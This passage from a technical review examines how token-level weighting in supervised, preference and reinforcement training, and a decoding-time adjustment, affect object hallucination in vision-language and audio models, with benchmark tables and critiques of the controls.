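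Chance alone is still unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Shen and colleagues trained nine versions each of LLaVA-1.5 7B and PaliGemma, varying the strength of the image-negative weights, the point in training at which the weights start and the amount of noise in the hidden image. All 18 versions had a lower CHAIR_S than ordinary training, though each model's nine versions share one baseline run. With PaliGemma, CHAIR_S fell steadily from 49.8% to 44.4% as the strength τ rose from 0.25 to 1.5. Stronger weights brought no further benefit with LLaVA, where CHAIR_S stayed between 51.2% and 52.2% while recall fell from 77.9% to 75.9%.

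### Shorter answers and fewer objects

A description with fewer objects has fewer chances to include an invented one. Suppose each object a model names has an 8% chance of being invented. A description with eight objects has a 49% chance of containing at least one invention, and a description with four has a 28% chance. Going from eight objects to four would lower CHAIR_S by about 20 points, even if the model was no more reliable about any single object. In practice CHAIR_I falls as well, because inventions are more common late in a description.

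In an extreme case from Zhai and colleagues, InstructBLIP 7B had a CHAIR_S of 1.4% when its descriptions averaged 2.3 words and less than one named object. On another set of images, with descriptions of about 108 words, its CHAIR_S was 72%.

The end-of-sequence method from *Less is More* shows how much stopping earlier can reduce fabrication. Every answer in the training data finishes with an end token, and ordinary training lowers that token's probability wherever the reference answer continues. Yue and colleagues argue that long reference captions therefore teach a model to keep writing after it has described everything it can see. Their method leaves the end token out of the softmax wherever the reference continues. The model still learns to stop where the reference stops, but training no longer discourages it from stopping sooner.

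Further training of this kind lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's CHAIR_S from 50.0% to 36.8%, average length from 100.6 to 76.2 and recall from 77.1% to 74.3%. Cutting off the last part of each description, without any training, also reduced hallucination but lowered recall more. In Shen and colleagues' comparison on LLaVA-Instruct, the end-of-sequence method reduced CHAIR_S from 57.0% to 24.4%, far more than any token weights did, but length fell from 105.3 to 56.9 and recall from 78.7% to 66.9%. With Bunny, whose descriptions stayed long (311.9 against 350.1), the method lowered CHAIR_S to 40.8% with no loss of recall. Image-negative weights lowered it to 40.4% but lost about a point of recall.

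Length does not explain the results for image-negative weights. Average length changed by less than 1% in four of the five settings and fell by 5% in the other. A larger change was plausible, because Yue and colleagues found that noise in the image makes the end token more likely. Shen and colleagues' score would therefore often class that token as image-negative and increase its weight.

A more serious concern is that recall was 0.5 to 1.9 points lower with image-negative weights than with ordinary training in eight of the nine comparisons. The models may have learned to name fewer doubtful objects, some of which were real. That could be worthwhile for a user who cares more about false claims than about missing details, but it is different from recognizing objects more accurately. PaliGemma's results are hard to explain this way alone, because CHAIR_S fell by 3.4 points and recall by only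 0.4 when τ rose from 0.5 to 1.5.

More recent work on other methods handles this problem better. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) reports F1 alongside CHAIR_I to check that a method doesn't just suppress mentions of objects. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a method that shortened descriptions from 61.1 to 29.6 words, then tests it again with both models limited to 64 tokens. CHAIR_S still fell, from 28.0% to 21.5%, but the new method's descriptions were still much shorter under the shared limit.

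### False labels and details the model cannot see

If a caption names something that is not in the picture, learning more from that word teaches the model to fabricate. About half the captions checked in Xiao and colleagues' study contained contradictions. One of the two datasets they sampled was the detailed-caption part of LLaVA's training data, which Shen and colleagues used in three of their five settings. The share of false words is much lower, since a long caption was counted even if it had only one mistake.

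Weighting can amplify or suppress a false label, depending on the score and the kind of mistake. Image-positive weights amplify mistakes that fit the scene, such as naming a fork on a laid table that has none, while image-negative weights amplify mistakes that clash with it, such as naming a dog in an empty street.

This could explain Shen and colleagues' results. If most false labels are plausible, image-positive weights would teach a model to name more real objects and to repeat more of the captions' mistakes, so recall would rise but hallucination would not fall. Shen and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe image-positive data as a mixture of useful visual information and noise. Nobody has checked which kind of mistake is more common in these captions.

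Correcting labels seems to help. In *HalluciDoctor* (2023), MiniGPT-4 scored between 4 and 8 points higher on three sets of POPE questions after training on a revised version of LLaVA's data than after training on the original. But false labels may matter less than true ones that the model cannot verify. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper on LLaVA-1.5, reports that hallucination fell significantly at higher image resolution, and suggests that models tolerate a few false labels but learn to hallucinate when captions contain more detail than they can see. Zhai and colleagues traced some of this detail to objects that people had labelled in COCO. GPT-4 wrote the captions from lists of these objects, some of which were so small or hidden that even a human would struggle to find them.

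When an object is too small for the model to detect, the model can learn to predict the object's name only from the rest of the scene or from the text. It will later predict the name from those same cues when the object is absent. A contrast score cannot identify this problem, just as it cannot identify a plausible false label.

Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested this explanation by rewriting captions. They asked a model questions about each detail in a caption, then had a language model remove the details the first model often got wrong, changing "three limousines" to "vehicles", for example. People judged 17.1% of LLaVA-7B's statements false after it was trained on the rewritten captions, compared with 33.4% after training on the originals. Its descriptions also shrank from 109 words to 55 and covered 31.8% of the reference details instead of 48.1%.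 PaliGemma's descriptions stayed about the same length, at 65 words instead of 62, and its share of false statements fell only from 20.4% to 18.3%. Unseen details are therefore a plausible cause of hallucination, but this experiment also changed how much the models wrote.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

There are three possible explanations for the gap between image-positive and image-negative weights. The gap may be due to chance. It may come from caption details that are false or not visible in the image, which image-positive weights amplify. Or image-positive weights may make a model more likely to name objects, and image-negative weights less likely, without changing how well it distinguishes objects in the image from those that are only expected. The last two explanations could both be true.

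Researchers could distinguish them by training a model in four ways: with ordinary training, image-positive weights, image-negative weights, and image-negative weights shuffled among the tokens of each answer. They would need five runs of each, with different seeds, and would then repeat the whole set on captions from which people had removed every detail that is false or too small to see.

Research on contrastive decoding shows why the control with shuffled weights is necessary. Contrastive decoding compares a model's predictions with and without a clear image while it generates an answer, and had produced large gains on POPE. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that these gains are misleading, and *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes them to changes in decoding behaviour rather than less hallucination.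 The 2026 paper recommends comparing such methods with controls that lack the component thought to produce the gains. Shuffling the weights would provide such a control here.

The comparison must also hold recall constant. Yue and colleagues cut descriptions at different points and plotted hallucination against recall. The same procedure would give a curve for each way of training, and the number of invented objects could be read off at equal recall. The explanations predict different results for the gap between image-positive and image-negative weights:

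| Explanation | Average of five runs | Corrected captions | Original captions, equal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | gap disappears | no gap | no gap |
| False or unseen details | gap remains | gap disappears | gap remains |
| Readiness to name objects | gap remains | gap remains | gap disappears |

Correcting the captions would take the most work. An easier version could add known mistakes to existing captions, some plausible and some not, and count how often each model later makes the same mistakes about new pictures. Training would take little time. Shen and colleagues needed 0.9 hours on four GPUs to train LLaVA-1.5 7B on the 23,000 detailed captions in the ordinary way and 1.1 hours with token weights, so all 40 runs would take about 42 hours on the same machine.

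## Token weighting in preference learning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Loss multiplication and logit sharpening both need a reference answer for the model to imitate. Models can also learn from pairs of better and worse answers, from rewards for answers they write themselves, or by distillation, which means copying the predictions of another model or of the same model given an easier input. Researchers have added dependence scores to all three. The work on answer pairs is the most relevant to hallucination, because its experiments measure fabrication more directly than most of the supervised ones.

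### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model:

reward of an answer = β × (ln probability under the model − ln probability under the reference model)

loss = −ln σ(reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer)

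Here β sets the strength, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both rewards start at zero, so the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.693. With a β of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.598 if training raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 1 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 1.

DPO has no explicit token weights, because an answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. But any opening tokens that the two answers share cancel out in the loss. If the preferred answer is "The bus is red" and the rejected one is "The bus is blue", the first three tokens have the same probabilities in both, so only "red" and "blue" affect the loss. If people produce the preferred answer by correcting the rejected one, DPO therefore already concentrates on the corrected words and the text after them.

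### Token Preference Optimization

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, added a dependence score to DPO. Their method, TPO, runs the model on the original image and on a copy with noise added, and takes the difference in each token's logit:

s = logit(original image) − logit(noised image)

It then turns the score into a token reward c:

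- in the preferred answer, c = 0.5 + σ(s)
- in the rejected answer, c = 1.5 − σ(s)

A token that the noise does not affect has a reward of 1. The reward enters the loss through an extra term for each token:

token's contribution = β × (ln p under the model − ln p under the reference model + ln(c under the model ÷ c under the reference model))

This is a second goal, which training can pursue by changing s. It is not an anchor weight, because it doesn't multiply anything the model already learns from the token. The loss falls as c rises in the preferred answer and as c falls in the rejected answer, so training pushes s up in both. TPO thus trains the model to make every token's logit depend more on the image, whether or not the token is correct, while the DPO part separates the two answers.

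The extra term acts most strongly on words that the image barely affects, rather than on anchor tokens. In the preferred answer, ln c rises with s at a rate of 0.25 when s is 0, 0.08 when s is 2 and less than 0.005 when s is 5. Gu and colleagues' measurements fit this. In the reference answers to MMHal's 96 questions, the average score of nouns and adjectives rose from 1.83 to 5.72 after training, and the average for all other words rose about as much, from 0.90 to 4.87. Part of the rise may mean nothing, since all the logits can rise together without changing any prediction.

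Gu and colleagues trained on about 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections to model answers. They tested the models on MMHal, on AMBER, which asks whether statements about an image are correct, and on HallusionBench, which includes questions about edited images. Each cell gives the result before this training, after DPO and after TPO.

| Model | AMBER F1 | MMHal hallucination rate | HallusionBench accuracy |
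|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 74.3 / 82.1 / 85.0 | 61.5% / 58.3% / 51.0% | 47.2 / 43.8 / 50.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 73.1 / 86.9 / 88.0 | 53.1% / 51.0% / 45.8% | 46.9 / 50.2 / 50.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 90.0 / 90.0 / 89.9 | 29.0% / 28.1% / 18.8% | 64.0 / 64.5 / 65.2 |

On AMBER, most of the improvement in the LLaVA models came from DPO. TPO's clearest advantage is on MMHal, where it produced five to nine fewer hallucinated answers than DPO. HallusionBench includes images that people edited so that general knowledge would give the wrong answer. With LLaVA-1.5 7B, accuracy on these edited images rose from 41.2% to 48.4%, while accuracy on the original images fell from 42.6% to 41.8%. One would expect this pattern if the model relied less on its language prior.

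The ablations on LLaVA-1.5 7B complicate that reading.

| Training | AMBER F1 | MMHal hallucination rate | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.1 | 58.3% | 43.8 |
| TPO | 85.0 | 51.0% | 50.2 |
| token rewards in preferred answers only | 84.5 | 56.3% | 50.4 |
| token rewards in rejected answers only | 84.8 | 53.1% | 49.9 |
| reversed token rewards | 80.7 | 64.6% | 48.6 |
| no added noise | 82.6 | 58.3% | 49.4 |
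| blank white image instead of noise | 82.7 | 55.2% | 49.3 |

Without added noise, the two images differ only by small losses from file conversion, so the scores should be close to zero and TPO should behave almost like DPO. It does on AMBER and MMHal, but on HallusionBench it is 5.6 points better than DPO. Even the reversed rewards, which teach the model to depend less on the image, beat DPO there by 4.8 points. The DPO run probably did unusually badly on HallusionBench, so TPO's gain over it is weak evidence about the effect of the token rewards.

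AMBER and MMHal give better support. On both, the intended rewards did best, the nearly inactive ones second and the reversed ones worst. The best and worst differed by 13 answers on MMHal. All these results come from one random seed. Gu and colleagues also report fewer invented objects in AMBER's description task, but not how much of each picture the descriptions covered. TPO took about 40% longer to train than DPO.

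### Weights inside the preference loss

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a method closer to loss multiplication, *CAT-PO*, on the same data. It multiplies each token's log-probability ratio in DPO by a weight that combines three numbers from the model itself: the token's attention to the image, how concentrated that attention is on a few patches, and the cosine similarity between the token's vector and the patches it attends to. Rescaling and a tanh function convert these into a relevance score T between 0 and 1. A token's weight is a constant plus T in the preferred answer, and the same constant plus 1 − T in the rejected answer.

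As a result, words shared by both answers no longer cancel in the loss. Suppose both answers begin with "A cat", and T is 0.2 for "A" and 0.7 for "cat". "A" has 0.6 more weight in the rejected answer than in the preferred one, so the loss pushes its probability down, even though nothing is wrong with it. "Cat" has 0.4 more weight in the preferred answer, so the loss pushes its probability up. Cat-PO limits these changes with a penalty, also weighted by token, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the reference model.

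| LLaVA-1.5 7B | CHAIR on AMBER | AMBER hallucination rate | MMHal hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 7.8% | 36.4% | 61.4% |
| DPO | 5.7% | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Cat-PO without the penalty | 5.1% | 26.9% | 53.0% |
| Cat-PO | 4.8% | 23.7% | 42.0% |

The weights alone lowered the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination by 0.4 percentage points, and adding the penalty lowered it by another 3.2. The penalty also accounts for most of the gain over DPO on MMHal. Zheng and colleagues did not test DPO with an unweighted penalty, so part of Cat-PO's advantage may be unrelated to visual relevance. However, weighting the 30% of tokens with the highest relevance reduced hallucination on MMHal more than weighting the 30% with the lowest, which supports weighting by relevance.

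Cat-PO may also make a model cautious. Its POPE precision of 95.2% and F1 of 84.0 imply that the model said "yes" to only about 4% of questions about absent objects but missed about a quarter of the objects that were present. There are no POPE results for DPO or the original model in the same test. There is also no measure of how many real objects the AMBER descriptions mention, so the model could be inventing fewer objects partly because it mentions fewer objects overall.

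### Rewarding the model's own answers

In policy-gradient training, a model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version, samples several answers to each question and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of five answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the correct answers have an advantage of 1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, with a limit on the size of each update.

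Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization (PGPO), the method that *Not All Tokens See Equally* introduced in April 2026, distributes the advantage unevenly. Its dependence score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with the image and those with the image tokens masked. Summing over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens would take too much memory, so PGPO estimates the divergence from the generated token alone, with the same formula as *PEAR*. It then compresses the scores with a logarithm and rescales them so that each answer's lowest becomes 0 and its highest about 1. With a rescaled score I, a threshold τ of 0.4 and a boost of 2, the weight is

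- I ÷ τ, if I is below τ
- 1 + 2 × (I − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), if I is at least τ

Finally, PGPO scales the weights so that they average 1 within each answer, and multiplies each token's advantage by its weight. Suppose 90 tokens of a 100-token answer have a rescaled score of 0.05 and ten have a score of 0.7. The raw weights are 0.125 and 2, which scale to 0.4 and 6.4. The ten anchor tokens then account for 64% of the learning signal instead of 10%. Scores this uneven are realistic, since *PRPO* (2026), a later method of the same kind, found that most generated tokens in a set of maths problems had a visual dependence below 0.1.

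The same work also compares the scores with independent labels, a check that supervised methods largely lack. GPT-5 received the image and question from a maths problem, along with Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answer, and listed the words that nobody could infer without the image. These words had a significantly higher average score than the others (p < 0.001). This supports the use of such scores, but a difference between averages can be significant even when the two groups overlap heavily. The comparison does not show what share of the words GPT-5 listed would be caught by a cut-off, or what share of high-scoring words GPT-5 did not list.

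PGPO achieved higher average accuracy than DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, across seven reasoning benchmarks and a vision-centred subset of one of them.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | VPPO | PGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 27.3 | 43.8 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.0 | 52.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |

The 18.7% gain reported in PGPO's abstract is the difference in points from the untrained model. DAPO alone provides about 16.6 of those points, and the weights add about two. VPPO, from *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives zero weight to all tokens except those with the highest visual dependence. It achieved most of the same improvement. PGPO took 10.6% longer than DAPO, and giving DAPO the extra time raised its average by only 0.1 points.

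An ablation on the 3B model tested the two parts of PGPO's weighting rule, boosting tokens with high scores and suppressing those with low scores. Accuracy on MathVerse was 58.8% with DAPO, 59.0% with boosting alone, 60.3% with suppression alone, and 62.1% with both. The paper concludes that suppressing irrelevant tokens matters more than boosting anchors. But after scaling, only the ratio between weights matters. In the 100-token example, boosting alone gives anchors 2.2 times the weight of other tokens, and suppression alone gives them 14 times. Suppression may therefore have scored higher simply because it creates a stronger contrast. The contrast also needs tuning, since two of the six combinations of threshold and boost did worse than DAPO on MathVerse.

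None of these benchmarks measures fabrication. The reward depends mainly on the final result, so a correct answer that mentions a nonexistent line in a diagram still gets a positive advantage, and PGPO may reinforce that mention more than the words around it.

Another experiment suggests that encouraging dependence on the image helps only up to a point. In *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) updated only the fifth of tokens where the model was least certain, and added a bonus for predictions that change when the image is masked. With Qwen3-VL-2B, average accuracy was 40.8% with GRPO, 41.5% with the selective updates alone and 43.0% with a bonus coefficient of 0.01. At 0.02, accuracy on the reasoning benchmarks fell to about GRPO's level, and at 0.1 training collapsed. Gong and colleagues explain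 that a large bonus makes the model more sensitive to the image without keeping its answers correct. They also found that attention to the image followed much the same course in correct and incorrect answers, which is a reason to doubt the attention part of Cat-PO's weights.

### Spoken and written versions of a question

Audio models often answer a spoken question worse than the same question in writing. *CORD* (2026), published in January by Baidu's ERNIE team and others, uses a model's response to the written question to teach it how to respond to the spoken one. The model writes an answer after hearing the question. At each position, CORD calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction based on the audio and the prediction the model would make from the text. Training reduces the weighted sum of these divergences:

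token weight = divergence weight × position weight

In CORD, the divergence weight is 2 for the 20 tokens with the largest divergence and 1 for the rest. The position weight falls steadily from 2 at the first token to 1 at the last. CORD also adds a GRPO reward for answers that a judge model considers equivalent to the model's own answer to the written question.

These weights measure how far the model's predictions from speech diverge from its predictions from text, not how much they depend on the audio. A model that understood speech perfectly would make the same predictions from the spoken and written versions, so every divergence would be zero even if the answer depended entirely on what it heard. The method also needs a written equivalent of the input, which exists for a spoken maths problem but not, in any complete form, for a street recording with a siren.

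CORD trained on 80,000 maths problems read aloud by a speech synthesiser. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2-Audio-7B on general knowledge (MMSU and OpenBookQA) and arithmetic (GSM8K).

| Input and training | MMSU | OpenBookQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| written questions, no further training | 44.5 | 68.8 | 40.5 |
| spoken questions, no further training | 36.0 | 51.2 | 20.7 |
| spoken questions, CORD with equal token weights | 37.4 | 51.2 | 36.1 |
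| spoken questions, CORD | 38.1 | 52.8 | 36.2 |

CORD closed 41.6% of the average gap between listening and reading, but the token weights added only 0.1 to 1.6 points on each test. The experiment introduced the divergence and position weights together, so their effects can't be separated. The weights also raise the total divergence loss relative to the GRPO loss, and no control gave every token the same larger weight to test whether this increase explains the gain. Large divergences tended to come early in an answer, but the correlation with position was weak (−0.139).

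These benchmarks all measure knowledge and reasoning, not fabrication. MMAU, which covers speech, music and other sounds, comes closest to testing perception. Average accuracy on MMAU fell slightly, from 60.8% to 60.0%, and accuracy on speech fell from 58.7% to 55.4%.

Other audio methods either measure hallucination or weight tokens, but none appears to do both with weights based on the audio. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) uses preference pairs with swapped soundtracks to stop models from inferring sounds from the picture. It reduced audio hallucination in Qwen2.5-Omni and video-SALMONN-2, and its best accuracy on AVHBench's audio questions was 79.9%. Some versions overcorrected, and their accuracy on questions about hallucinated visual content fell below the original model's.

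*Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains the model to prefer the same correct answer more strongly with the original recording than with a degraded copy. The difference in the answer's log probability between the two recordings is the sum of its tokens' signed log-probability differences, the same score that Lee and Hwang compute for images. The method increases this sum while weighting all tokens equally.

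When audio training weights tokens, it does so for other reasons. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) excludes generated speech tokens from the DPO loss because including them made the speech drift from the text. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) weights speech tokens by how much two contrasting models' predictions differ, to improve a voice generator. The closest test of anchor weights for audio is therefore still M2K-VDG's evaluation on questions about music, where the accuracy results were mixed.

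### What carries over to a supervised loss

TPO and Cat-PO each did better than DPO on the same preference pairs, which strengthens the case that information about individual tokens can reduce hallucination. Reversing TPO's rewards also made hallucination worse. In Shen and colleagues' supervised experiments, however, the weights that favoured image-dependent words were the less reliable ones.

The training data may explain the difference. The RLHF-V pairs contain human corrections, so the image-dependent words in a preferred answer are mostly true, and many of the false ones are in the rejected answer, so DPO makes them less likely. Ordinary caption data contains no such corrections, which may be why image-positive weights worked less well there. Nobody has tried the same weights on both kinds of data.

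Policy-gradient training also differs from supervised training because the reward determines whether an update encourages or discourages a word. An unsigned score can therefore be useful. PGPO, for example, reinforces anchors in correct answers and suppresses them in wrong ones. Such a score is less safe in a supervised loss, which encourages every label, true or false. PGPO's two-point gain is thus evidence for weighting an advantage, but at most weak evidence about weighting cross-entropy.

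### Changing the output instead of the model

All these methods change the model's parameters. *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, from August 2026, leaves them unchanged and instead adjusts the logits as the model generates text. It multiplies the internal vector at each image position by the matrix that produces the logits, then uses the result to rank the whole vocabulary at that position. A token's visual evidence is the average of 1 ÷ rank over all image positions. For example, if an image has four positions and "dog" ranks 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th at them, its evidence is 0.278.

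Some words routinely rank higher than others, so ReWEIGH compares each token with its own typical evidence, the median over 500 unlabelled images:

penalty = β × (typical evidence − evidence in this image) ÷ overall median evidence

The method limits the fraction to between 0 and 1 and subtracts the penalty from the token's logit. A token with at least its typical evidence gets no penalty. In an invented example where the typical evidence is 0.020, the evidence for this image is 0.008, the overall median is 0.015 and β is 0.9, the penalty is 0.72, which roughly halves the token's odds against the alternatives.

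On four 7B models, CHAIR_I fell by between 10.3% and 21.3% of its original value. These are the results for three of them, along with an F1 score for object mentions, which also reflects objects the model omits.

| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.6% → 44.8% | 15.6% → 12.7% | 80.7 → 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.6% → 25.4% | 9.6% → 7.5% | 70.8 → 71.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 49.6% → 46.0% | 14.0% → 12.5% | 79.0 → 79.8 |

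If F1 combines object recall with the share of mentioned objects that are real, LLaVA's recall fell by about two points, so the method suppressed some real objects in that model. LLaVA's accuracy on AMBER's questions about whether statements are correct stayed at 72.0%.

ReWEIGH includes a kind of control that the logit sharpening experiments lack. When LLaVA was given the evidence from a different image and everything else stayed the same, CHAIR_S was 50.2%, so most of the reduction depends on using the correct image. Shuffling the typical values among tokens raised CHAIR_S to 56.0%, higher than with no intervention.

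The 7.8-point fall in LLaVA's CHAIR_S is similar to the best result Shen and colleagues obtained by reweighting the training loss, although the test images and baselines differ. ReWEIGH needs access to the model's internal states and a separate calibration for each model, but adds only 2.4% to answer generation time. A new training loss would have to reduce hallucination more than ReWEIGH does, or add to its effect, to justify retraining a model for that purpose alone.
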